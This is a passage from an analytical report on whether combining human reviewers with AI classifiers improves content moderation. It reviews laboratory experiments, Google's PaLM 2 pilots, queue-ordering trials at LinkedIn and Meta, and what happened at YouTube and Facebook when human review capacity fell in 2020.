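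Some arithmetic shows how demanding that is. Suppose the AI is right on a share $a$ of yes-or-no decisions. A reviewer who sees its answer overrules it with probability $v$ when it is wrong and with probability $u$ when it is right. The reviewer then corrects $(1-a)v$ of all decisions and spoils $au$ of them, so the pair beats the AI alone only if

$$\frac{v}{u} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If an AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 19, so a reviewer who overrules 2% of the right answers would have to catch 38% of the wrong ones to break even. Review that raises accuracy can therefore start to lower it when the classifier improves, even if the reviewers don't change.

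This finding applies when a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision, as in nearly all of the meta-analysis. It does not apply to escalation. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from –0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be positive or negative.

One of the three is close to triage. Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to predict how well people would classify them, then gave each image to the people or the model, whichever was more likely to get it right. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people alone were right 67% of the time, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%. In the second, physical therapists corrected the AI's reading of particular features of a patient's movement before it produced an assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI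 alone 87% and the combination 93%. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, and the edited versions were worse than the summaries people wrote unaided.

One of the paper's referees, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected to measuring average performance. The referee argued that organisations keep people involved in high-stakes work because they fear rare, terrible errors, which barely affect an average. The objection was to an earlier draft, but it still applies. Vaccaro and colleagues concede in the final version that a person who lowers average accuracy may be worth having if they prevent the worst mistakes. For a platform, a missed threat to a child may matter more than a hundred misjudged insults. The meta-analysis gives no reason to think that reviewers catch such cases, but its average effect of –0.23 doesn't settle whether human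 review is worthwhile.

### Who should hand over to whom

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared letting people decide how to divide the work with letting the AI decide. They recruited 449 Mechanical Turk workers to label 100 photographs, choosing among ten labels for each, at five cents per correct answer. People working alone were right 71.7% of the time, and an image classifier was right 77% of the time.

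One group could press a button to give any photograph to the classifier. Their accuracy was 74.0%, which was not significantly better than that of people without the button and was worse than the classifier's alone. In the reverse arrangement, a simple rule passed a photograph to a person whenever the classifier's confidence was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. This arrangement reached 87.0% accuracy. A perfect division of the photographs would have reached 89.9%, so the rule achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. Only three of the 146 people in this arrangement brought the combined accuracy below that of the classifier alone.

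The researchers calculated the 87.0% after participants had labelled all 100 photographs, using their answers only where the classifier had been unsure. Unlike moderators, the participants did not work through a queue made up entirely of hard cases.

A second experiment, with 453 workers, looked into why people delegated so badly. The reason was that they judged their own ability poorly, not that they disliked the AI. When the researchers explained a good rule (keep a photograph only if you are certain), people followed it and handed over many more photographs. When the software enforced the rule, accuracy rose by 2.7 points over free choice but was still no better than the classifier's alone. On the photographs people kept, their accuracy rose with their certainty, from 43% at the lowest of four levels to 87% at the highest. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label,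 they were no more likely to hand over the harder ones. The classifier's confidence was a much better guide to its ability, in the sense that it averaged 76.9% and the classifier was right on 77 photographs out of 100.

This favours triaging cases by the classifier's score over giving reviewers a tool to consult when they feel unsure. It also shows that triage depends on the quality of those scores. Two more recent experiments with language models had confidence scores of very different quality, and their results differed accordingly.

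The first, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts was used as its confidence. This measure tracked accuracy fairly well, although it had been a poor guide on the medical questions in the previous section. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. The 475 Prolific participants were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

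On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the AI's verdicts agreed, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human majority's was 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The break-even formula gives the same gain of 1.6 points, which is 14.6% of the sentences times the 10.8-point gap. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it did best on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI. A bigger limitation for a platform is that each sentence received an average of five or six human ratings, whereas many posts get one reviewer.

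The second experiment gave weaker support for combining people and AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 Prolific participants questions from eight existing tests, covering specialist knowledge, long documents, web research and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the participants' majority answer was correct on 49.9%. The best hybrid reached 69.3%. With this sample size, a true gain of 0.4 points would reach statistical significance only about one time in twenty, so the experiment can't distinguish it from no gain.

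The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect escalation would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The hybrid captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain, largely because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception items, its confidence was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This is worrying for moderation, since scammers and people who disguise threats are also trying to deceive. On one deception test, people noticed manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats, and a better signal for escalation might exploit that difference.

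| Experiment and task | What decided who answered | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fügener and colleagues, photographs | People's choice | 71.7% | 77.0% | 74.0% |
| Fügener and colleagues, photographs | AI's confidence | 71.7% | 77.0% | 87.0% |
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | AI's confidence | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, mixed questions | AI's and people's confidence | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

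The best rules in the last row also used the participants' confidence, which a platform can learn only after paying for their answers. None of the participants were professional reviewers, and specialists might have done far better on the specialist questions. A stronger model would leave fewer errors for people to correct, so adding human review would help less.

### Deciding in advance where to trust a moderation model

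Unlike those tasks, the one in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) was moderation. People decide beforehand which comments a model may act on, rather than judging individual comments. A participant searches for a word, looks at how the model has labelled comments containing it, and may then add the word as a rule. The system reports a comment only if it contains one of the chosen words and the model predicts that it is toxic.

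The researchers recruited 240 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom said they knew little or nothing about content moderation. One group wrote ordinary keyword rules, which report every comment containing a chosen word, as volunteer Reddit moderators already do with a tool called AutoModerator. The other three groups saw the model's predictions, with varying amounts of explanation. Half the participants worked on Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the researchers had trained the model on, and half on Reddit comments, where the model was much weaker.

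On both sites, the participants' rules made the model's reports more precise than without them. On Wikipedia, the combination also beat the ordinary keyword rules, so it did better than either people or the model alone. This was partly because it could use words that don't work as plain keywords. Reporting every comment that contains "you" would include many harmless ones, but the model could often distinguish a personal attack from a normal form of address.

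On Reddit the combination was no better than ordinary keyword rules. When the researchers scored each person's rules as a set, participants who saw a list of the words the model relied on most did worse than those with no model. The list seems to have steered them towards a common swear word that Reddit users often write without hostility. So the AI helped when the model was good but could mislead when it was poor, and moderators cannot easily tell which they have without labelled comments. The researchers had met this problem outside the laboratory, when moderators of a Reddit community asked them to switch off a version of the model because of false positives.

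Two features of the design limit what the Wikipedia result means. First, these rules can only remove the model's reports, so the system catches fewer toxic comments than the model would alone. Lai and colleagues deliberately measured precision and coverage rather than recall because, they argue, volunteer moderators can't deal with everything. Second, "people alone" here means people writing lists of words. A reviewer who reads each comment would be a much stronger competitor, though far more expensive.

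### Explanations for professional moderators

Explaining a classifier's advice has not generally helped reviewers see when it is wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine papers, including one on toxic online comments. People given advice with an explanation did better than people working alone, by 0.59 standard deviations. Compared with people given the same kind of advice without an explanation, their gain was only 0.07 standard deviations, too small to detect reliably (confidence interval –0.15 to 0.30).

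Platforms want more than accuracy, and explanations might save moderators time. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested this with 25 experienced professional moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts in three batches of 800. In one batch, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw the post with its key phrases marked, such as the words that named the target and those that compared the target to an animal.

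Quoting the rule had no effect on speed, and most moderators later said they looked at it only when in doubt. Marking the phrases saved 1.34 seconds per post out of an average of 18.14, or 7.4%. Neither changed accuracy significantly. With the phrases marked, nine moderators became significantly faster, three became significantly slower, and the other 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had seen the marked posts in their first batch, when they were still getting used to the material, so the true benefit may be a little larger.

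The researchers took the explanations in this experiment from an existing dataset and improved them by hand, because the best available model produced explanations too poor to test. They then planted errors, so that in each batch 10% of the posts broke no rule and another 10% broke one but came with a wrong explanation. The result therefore shows what very good explanations could do, and explanations generated by a model in 2024 might have saved less time.

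The experiment also cannot show synergy. Every post was a suspected violation and 90% were actual violations, so a program that removed everything would have been right 90% of the time. Individual moderators who saw only the post were right between 73% and 92% of the time. That comparison depends on how the researchers chose the posts, and it would be very different in a queue where most reports are mistaken. Even the moderators' scores are doubtful, because they were marked against the judgments of crowdworkers, who were probably worse at the job than the moderators.

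The most encouraging result is that, despite the planted errors, moderators were not significantly less accurate on acceptable posts or on posts with wrong explanations than they were without help. Calabrese and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. Professionals who know the policy by heart may be harder to mislead, but with 25 participants from one company, this is only a reasonable guess.

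### When people accept the wrong answer

Overreliance is easy to miss if an experiment reports only overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues took the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed participants its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But accuracy improved by 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on items it had got wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

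Such gains do little for a hybrid, because they come mostly from people agreeing with answers the AI would have given anyway. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. That term is slightly too strong for the average results, since participants did not get worse on the items the AI got wrong, though they did not improve much on them either.

Breaking a question into parts and asking people only about the doubtful ones avoided this lopsided pattern, but it did not help at all on the deception items. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced sub-questions about the gardening advice but none about whether anyone was being deceived. A moderation tool that checks a post's claims one by one could miss a scam in the same way.

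Across ten experiments, Jain and colleagues systematically varied whether people saw an AI fact-checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence led people to accept wrong answers. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people received only this evidence for the sentences escalated to them, the hybrid's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The equivalent in moderation would be to show a reviewer the account's history or the meaning of a slang term, and to hide the classifier's score.

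As the participants gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate than they were unaided. Professional moderators have had far more practice than anyone in that experiment, so a display that helps crowdworkers in their first hour may not help moderators, or may even hinder them. A company that tests a new tool for an afternoon could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

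## Trials on live review queues

Unlike laboratory studies, trials on live queues involve working reviewers, current posts and the usual large number of mistaken reports. But nobody knows the right answers beforehand, and the company running a trial chooses which results to publish. The most detailed public account is still the Google study that Thomas and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. It combines an offline test on past decisions with two pilots on a live queue.

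### Google's offline test

The offline test used 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged, most of them between August and October 2023. The reviewers had found 10,000 violations of each of four policies (hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation) and 10,000 comments that broke no policy. The LLM, PaLM 2, was then Google's main language model. It received the text of one policy and one comment, and answered yes or no to whether the comment broke the policy. It generally did best when the prompt also contained five similar comments with the reviewers' verdicts. With those examples, its answers matched the reviewers' decisions 98% of the time for election misinformation and 90% to 91% of the time for the other three policies.

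When the researchers reversed one of the five example verdicts, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the policy.

The researchers also rejudged 500 of the comments. They disagreed with at most 2% of the violations that reviewers had found, but they thought 8% of the comments that reviewers had cleared were violations. They couldn't decide on another 15% of the cleared comments without seeing the surrounding conversation. If the researchers were right, most of the reviewers' errors were missed violations.

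The most useful evidence about combining the two comes from the researchers' judgments of a sample of the 5,896 disagreements. When the results are weighted by the number of disagreements under each policy, the LLM was right in about 42% of cases and the reviewers in about 47%, with the rest undecidable. Applied to all the disagreements, those rates imply that the LLM would have caught roughly 2,500 reviewer errors and the reviewers would have caught roughly 2,800 LLM errors. A perfect judge who settled every disagreement could therefore have beaten both, but this would have required a further opinion on 7.4% of decisions.

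The LLM and the reviewer also made different kinds of mistakes. The LLM flagged a friendly-looking comment containing "88", a Nazi code that the reviewer had apparently overlooked. But it treated COVID-19 conspiracy theories as election misinformation, although the policy did not cover them.

A real queue would achieve only part of this gain. Another reviewer would settle each disagreement, and that person would have the same training and probably make some of the same mistakes. No one would recheck errors that the LLM and the first reviewer share. Disagreements would also be more common, because most reports in a real queue are mistaken, while half the comments in each test were violations. If one report in ten were correct and the error rates on hate speech stayed the same, disagreements would rise from about 9% of decisions to 12%.

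### Filtering the queue

For the first live pilot, Thomas and colleagues randomly sampled 2,700 reported items over 30 days from a queue covering more than 20 policies. Each item went to both the LLM and the normal review process. The LLM ran in "shadow mode", meaning the researchers recorded its verdicts but did not act on them. They estimated that it could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue while passing 95.1% of the violations to reviewers.

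If the sample had the same mix as the whole queue, where about 10% of reports were correct, the published rates imply these approximate counts:

| | Violations | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed to reviewers | 257 | 1,323 | 1,580 |
| Filtered out | 13 | 1,107 | 1,120 |
| Total | 270 | 2,430 | 2,700 |

About one violation in twenty would have gone unseen. The sample contained only 270 violations, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 97%. The paper doesn't break down the missed violations by severity, so a missed death threat counts the same as a missed insult.

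Whether the filter is worth using depends on how the platform uses the time saved. If reviewers already get through every report, the filter saves 1,120 reviews but misses 13 violations. If there is a long backlog of similar reports, reviewers could use that time to check more filtered reports, about 16% of which are violations, compared with 10% of unfiltered reports. In 2,700 reviews, they would find about 440 violations rather than 270. A platform with too few reviewers could therefore catch more violations overall with the filter, even though it misses some, but Google did not test this directly.

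The LLM did much worse on the live queue than in the offline test. At about 95% recall, it had filtered out 85% to 99% of acceptable comments offline, but the live figures imply only about 46%. One reason is that the pilot used a single prompt for all the policies. Another may be that people tend to report posts that at least look bad.

The pilot also treated the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so some of the 13 may be acceptable posts that a reviewer wrongly judged to be violations. The pilot isn't a fair test of the LLM alone, because the researchers set the threshold for filtering, and a system meant to remove posts by itself would need a much higher one. If Google had removed everything the LLM passed on at the pilot's threshold, about 84% of the removals would have been wrong.

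### Highlighting words for reviewers

In the other pilot, the LLM picked out the words that suggested a violation, and the review tool highlighted them in the post. Reviewers who had opted in used the highlights for two weeks. Thomas and colleagues compared their decisions with those the same reviewers had made in the previous two weeks, using more than 500 items from each period. Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11, with no significant change in review time.

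This is a weak design even as a test of augmentation. Using the same reviewers removes differences in skill between groups, but it doesn't control for anything else that changed between the two fortnights, such as the mix of reports or the reviewers' understanding of a policy. Volunteers may also take more care when they know they are trying a new tool. Switching the highlights on at random for half of each reviewer's items would have dealt with most of these problems.

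The reported significance is also hard to reconcile with the sample size. If a tenth of the sampled items were violations, as in the whole queue, each period contained only about 50 violations, and a 9-point rise in recall means catching four or five more. Chance could easily produce that difference, yet the paper reports p < 0.001. The sample may have had a much higher share of violations than the queue, but the paper doesn't give the number of violations in it or the starting recall and precision.

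Google's existing quality-control system supplied the correct answers for this pilot, which is better than letting the reviewers grade their own work. The standard is still imperfect, because auditors' judgments are subjective too, as Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) warn in another Google paper, *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*.

Nearly the opposite happened in the Snapchat experiment described earlier, where marking phrases made professional moderators faster but no more accurate. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Snapchat's moderators were applying one policy to posts that nearly all broke it, while Google's were looking for a breach of any of 20-odd policies among mostly acceptable reports, where a breach is easier to overlook. Written explanations also may not work as well as highlights. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are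 embedded at every stage of abuse detection* describes research in which fluent writing made moderators more likely to accept an LLM's incorrect explanations.

### What has changed since PaLM 2

PaLM 2 is several generations old, and some of the difficulties in the Google study were specific to it. It could process only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and it performed poorly with long policies. Putting all four policies into one prompt lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points, with the largest loss on the policy that came last. The researchers therefore simplified the rules for the live pilot. For example, they merged bans on dehumanising people and on stereotyping them by race into a ban on any mention of a person's race. A filter with such a broad rule will pass many acceptable posts to reviewers.

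Current models can process much longer policies in full, so they should be able to filter out more at the same recall. Meta now claims its AI makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, whereas in Google's offline test the reviewers did slightly better. But Google has not published a repeat of either pilot with a newer model, so nobody outside the company knows whether highlights would still help. The study covered only English text. Later trials have included images and video, but mostly without human reviewers.

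### Suggestions for video reviewers

Before its work with LLMs, Google tested similar help for video reviewers, who often have no time to watch everything. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to find the parts of a video most likely to break a policy. An early version of the tool plotted the classifier's scores for seven policies along the video's timeline. A later version also proposed specific segments that might break any of 18 policies, and reviewers could accept or reject each one.

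Two ordinary reviewers and one more experienced reviewer judged each video independently, and the experienced reviewer's decision counted as correct. On ordinary traffic, the graphs raised the ordinary reviewers' precision by about 10% and their recall by about 1%, compared with no help. Adding the proposed segments raised precision by a further 10% and recall by 6%. These are relative increases and the paper omits the starting levels, so a 10% rise could mean from 50% to 55% or from 80% to 88%. The graphs also shortened reviews of violating videos, by 14% for those over ten minutes and 20% for those over half an hour. With the proposed segments, reviews took 3% longer, but reviewers marked 24% more violating segments.

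Deodhar and colleagues looked for overreliance and found little. Reviewers accepted 35% of the proposed segments, close to the 40% precision that the researchers had set as a minimum for the classifier, and 56% of the violations they marked did not overlap with any suggestion. They were clearly not accepting everything the tool proposed, but they may have accepted the wrong suggestions even if they accepted about the right number. The paper also describes the experienced reviewers as looking beyond the classifier's hints, which suggests that they saw the hints too. If they did, a misleading hint could have led both groups to make the same mistake, which would then have been counted as a correct decision.

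There is no result for the classifier deciding alone. It would have done badly at this setting, because the researchers had tuned it to miss as little as possible and relied on people to reject its false positives.

### Changing the order of the queue

A classifier can also help reviewers without influencing their verdicts, by ordering their queue. LinkedIn used to review items in order of arrival, with hundreds of thousands waiting each week, according to Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn's Content Moderation*. It then trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions to move likely violations to the front. LinkedIn says this cut the average time to catch a violation by about 60%.

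Reordering can have that effect without improving any decisions. Suppose a reviewer has 100 posts waiting, ten of them violations, and takes a minute over each. If the reviewer works in order of arrival, it takes about 50 minutes on average to reach a violation. If all ten violations are at the front, it takes five or six. Any violations that the model ranks low may wait longer than before, and the average doesn't show this.

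LinkedIn's system also decides about 10% of queued items without a person. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company calls the system's precision on these items "better than the performance of a typical human reviewer". This claim covers only the classifier's easiest tenth of the queue, and it depends on whose labels counted as correct. The published figures include neither recall nor the accuracy of the combined system.

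Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same move away from chronological order. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later tested a further change in a much more rigorous trial, described in *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022). Meta had many classifiers, each built for a particular type of violation, and their scores were not comparable. The new system rescaled each score according to how serious reviewers had recently found posts with similar scores. It updated these adjustments every five minutes and sent some uncertain posts to reviewers partly to learn from their decisions.

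For 12 days in August 2021, reviewers handled about 1.18 million items in the old order and 0.96 million in the new one. The outcome was "integrity value", which gives more weight to severe violations and to those likely to attract many more views. With the same reviewer capacity, the new order raised integrity value by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed another 780,000 hours of review a year to match the new one. Reviewers made the final decisions in both groups, so the trial is good evidence that a better classifier can make reviewers more productive, but it did not test whether they decide better than the classifier would.

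Facebook has also tried to reduce the number of people who judge each item. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that estimates how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake and weights their verdicts accordingly. It can combine these verdicts with a classifier's score, which it treats as the verdict of one more reviewer, and it requests another human review only if the result is still too uncertain.

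Facebook (2020) reports that CLARA needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting in production. But the published curve of accuracy against number of reviews is based on simulated mistakes, and Facebook acknowledges that real reviewers make more mistakes on harder items. If the classifier struggles with the same items, CLARA gives too much weight to agreement between the classifier and reviewers.

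### Trials that left the reviewers out

Several recent deployments compare one automated system with another. Running an LLM on every image was too expensive for Google Ads, so Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) narrowed 400 million images down to about 400,000, had an LLM judge those, and copied its verdicts to near-identical images (*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*). Under a single policy on sexual content, this found about twice as many violations as an older model, with higher precision. Copying verdicts also copies errors, so human checks on the 400,000 might be unusually valuable, but Qiao and colleagues report no test of that.

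*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system at TikTok. A lightweight program compares new videos with known bad ones and filters out 97.5% of the traffic, then a model that interprets both images and text judges the rest. In a live A/B test on 12 types of violation, automatic actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. But the offline test used only videos that the first stage had passed on, so its results leave out any violations missed at that stage, a risk Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report whether reviewers' workload fell or whether reviewers would have agreed with the extra removals.

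Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, trained a small model on its own moderators' decisions, and it was more accurate than a much larger general model. *VLM as Policy* (2025) compares several models on 1,000 videos that experienced moderators had labelled. Kuaishou's model was right on 92.4%, although it still missed 15% of violations, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 76.2%. When the Kuaishou model's label conflicts with users' reactions, a person decides the case, and the company uses the answer to train the next version, so reviewers also contribute to accuracy on videos they never see.

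Kuaishou judges its live system mainly by how often users report videos, which avoids the need for reviewers to establish the correct label for each one. But a platform can also reduce reports by removing acceptable videos that some viewers dislike, so false positives can improve the result.

### Which comparisons the trials made

| Trial | Reviewers alone | Classifier alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
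| Thomas and colleagues, offline | Treated as the truth | Accuracy | Simulated |
| Thomas and colleagues, filtering | Treated as the truth | At one threshold | Estimated |
| Thomas and colleagues, highlights | Precision, recall, time | Not measured | Precision, recall, time |
| Deodhar and colleagues | Precision, recall, time | Not measured | Precision, recall, time |
| LinkedIn's queue | Speed | Claimed precision on 10% of items | Speed and volume |
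| Avadhanula and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Harm found, two orderings |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Number of reviews | Not measured | Number of reviews |
| Qiao and colleagues | Not measured | Precision, violations found | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Not measured | Precision, volume | Not measured |
| *VLM as Policy* | Treated as the truth | Accuracy | Not measured |

None of these trials measured the accuracy of the classifier alone, reviewers alone and the two combined on the same live items against an independent standard. The two that measured reviewers' accuracy with and without AI help found that reviewers were more accurate with it, but neither could test whether they were also more accurate than the classifier alone.

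A wider search by Gabani (2026), *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, had similar results. Of 14 sources on LLMs in moderation, only one had primary evidence from human participants or users, while four covered speed, cost or efficiency. One person did all the coding, so the exact counts may be off. Gabani suggests that companies publish little partly because details of their systems would help people evade them. That is a good reason to withhold thresholds and prompts, but overall error rates for the three conditions would reveal much less.

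The missing trial would not have to be enormous. A platform could give a random sample of reports to the classifier, to reviewers who cannot see its verdicts, and to a separate group of reviewers who use it as usual. Policy specialists would then judge every item without knowing who had decided what. Distinguishing 90% recall from 95% would take roughly 300 to 450 violations. A queue like Google's would yield that many from 3,000 to 4,500 reports, compared with the 2,700 reports in Google's shadow pilot.

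## What happened when platforms cut or changed human review

Without such a trial, the next best evidence comes from natural experiments in which a platform suddenly had fewer reviewers, or gave its classifiers more or less authority, and kept publishing figures. If mistakes rise when reviewers leave and fall when they return, the reviewers were probably preventing some of them. But companies almost never change staffing without also changing thresholds, rules or models, any of which can shift the same figures.

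The cleanest case is from 2020, when platforms sent reviewers home because of the pandemic rather than because of how well the reviewers or the classifiers were performing.

### YouTube in 2020

Before the pandemic, YouTube's classifiers flagged suspect videos and people then judged them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When lockdowns greatly reduced the number of reviewers, the company let the software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some of them would be acceptable. The other option it saw was to flag only as many videos as the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

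| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 164,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal totals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*. The increase is slightly less than the doubling that YouTube described. The numbers of reinstated videos come from the Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020). That page also gives 116,000 appeals for the first quarter, but the table uses 164,000, the number implied by YouTube's 25% reinstatement rate.

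People appealed against almost the same share of removals in both quarters, a little under 3%, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. If the usual kinds of removal led to as many appeals as before, with the same success rate, then the other 161,000 appeals in the second quarter were against the extra removals, and 119,000 of them (74%) led to reinstatement.

Applying that 74% to all the extra removals would be a mistake, because hardly anyone contested them. But 160,000 is surely too low a count of the acceptable videos that YouTube took down. If reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos in a quarter, and YouTube was now removing many such videos without review, wrongful removals could easily have been several times the number of reinstatements.

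YouTube changed several other things along with its staffing. It widened what its software would remove, so the figures don't show how accurate the classifiers would have been at a more cautious threshold. It assigned extra staff to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for most removals that no person had reviewed. With less at stake, creators with weak cases may not have bothered to appeal, which would have raised the success rate of appeals even if the removals were no worse.

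The figures also don't show how many more real violations YouTube caught by removing more videos. YouTube argued that leaving dangerous videos up would be worse than taking harmless ones down, and nothing in the table contradicts that. The quarter's data show how much reviewers had contributed to precision, but not whether removing more videos in their absence was the wrong choice.

In September 2020, YouTube began bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times, as quoted by Tubefilter, that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". The decision is informative because YouTube had by then run the more automated system for months and could see its errors in far more detail than it published. It could have reduced wrongful removals at no expense by raising the software's thresholds, but the software would then have missed more violations.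 Reviewers let a company flag content broadly and still clear much of what is wrongly flagged.

This is evidence of what managers believed, and complaints from creators may have influenced them as much as error rates did. But the preference for human review has outlasted the pandemic. YouTube says on its help pages that in most cases its systems still only flag content and a trained reviewer decides whether to act, and that people also handle appeals. Its 2020 classifiers were much weaker than current models, so the episode is poor evidence of how many reviewers YouTube would need today.

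### Facebook and Instagram in the same months

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, and its removals rose in some categories and fell in others. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, gives the figures for hate speech and terrorism, and Gizmodo (2020) gives those for self-injury and child exploitation.

| Posts acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
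|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | –46% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 481,000 | about –52% |

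Rosen, then Facebook's head of integrity, credits the increases in hate speech removals to technology. The company had improved or extended its automated detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese during the same half-year. He attributes the decreases in removals of posts about suicide and child exploitation to a shortage of reviewers, because Facebook relied heavily on people to judge those posts.

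In those areas, reviewers' decisions settle individual cases and also help software find identical and near-identical copies. If a banned image has 20 copies in circulation, skipping one review can leave 21 posts up. A shortage of reviewers can therefore reduce removals by much more than the number of reviews lost, and human review can improve recall as well as precision.

Data from the next quarter support Rosen's explanation. Facebook had brought many reviewers back online by August. Between the second and third quarters, removals of suicide and self-injury posts on Instagram rose from 277,400 to 1.3 million, and removals for child exploitation went from 481,000 back to 1 million, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). Hate speech removals on Instagram doubled again, to 6.5 million, but they had also risen when the reviewers left, so staffing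 can't have been the main cause. Instagram's child exploitation removals fell and then recovered in step with staffing, which is much harder to explain any other way.

Self-injury posts on Facebook itself are a weaker example than they seem. Gizmodo puts the figure for the last quarter of 2019 at 5 million. Most of the fall, from 5 million to 1.7 million, had happened by the end of March, when reviewers had been at home for a few weeks at most, so something else was already reducing the number. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company has since revised some of its 2020 counts, including this one.

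Removals are a poor substitute for error rates because they depend on both how much people post and how much the company catches. Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, would have helped to separate the two. But the data sheet that accompanied Rosen's post, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), gives only an upper bound for self-injury posts, less than 0.05% of views, so a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% would not show up. Facebook did not calculate prevalence for nudity or graphic violence that quarter.

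Facebook's appeals data can't measure wrongful removals either, because the company often couldn't offer appeals, and the few people who got one are not comparable with those who appealed before. So nobody outside the company knows how many of the additional 12.9 million hate speech removals on Facebook were wrong. At YouTube, where appeals continued, the success rate of appeals doubled.

When YouTube and Facebook lost human review capacity, different errors increased at each company. YouTube let its software act without human review and removed more acceptable videos. Facebook's software depended on people for some kinds of material, and the company found less of that material.

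### Meta cuts back automation in 2025

In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the automated processes platforms were adopting should be highly transparent. Six years later, York and McSherry (2026) revisited that argument in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. Meta took an indirect route to automated moderation, reducing the role of its classifiers at the start of 2025.

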